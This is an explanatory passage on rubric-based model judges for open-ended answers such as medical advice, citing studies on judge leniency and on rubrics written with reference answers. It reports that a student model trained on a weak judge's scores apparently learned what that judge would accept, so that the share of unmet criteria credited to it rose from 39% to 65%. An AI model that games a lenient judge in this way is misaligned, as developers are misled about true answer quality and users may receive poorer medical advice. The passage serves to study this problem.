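For open-ended answers, such as medical advice, developers often give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Xu and Zhang's gate uses this kind of check to decide which expert may teach. Rubric judges also tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger models. On medical questions, the weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and denied 6.8% of met ones. On science questions, it credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and denied 4.4% of met ones.

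These errors can matter more as a student trains on the judge's scores. Under the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. Part of that rise could occur with a constant error rate, because real improvements get rarer during training. But the share did not rise this way under a stronger judge, which suggests that the student was also learning what the weak judge would accept. The problem is therefore more serious for a student's reward than for a gate that checks a frozen teacher's answers.

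A stronger judge does not help if the rubric leaves out something important. In the same study, judges that did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the student trained with the stronger judge on 78.4% of prompts. Rubrics written with the help of reference answers work better. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a student trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 32.0 for a student trained with rubrics written without reference answers. Developers who use rubrics because no reference answers exist would not have that option.
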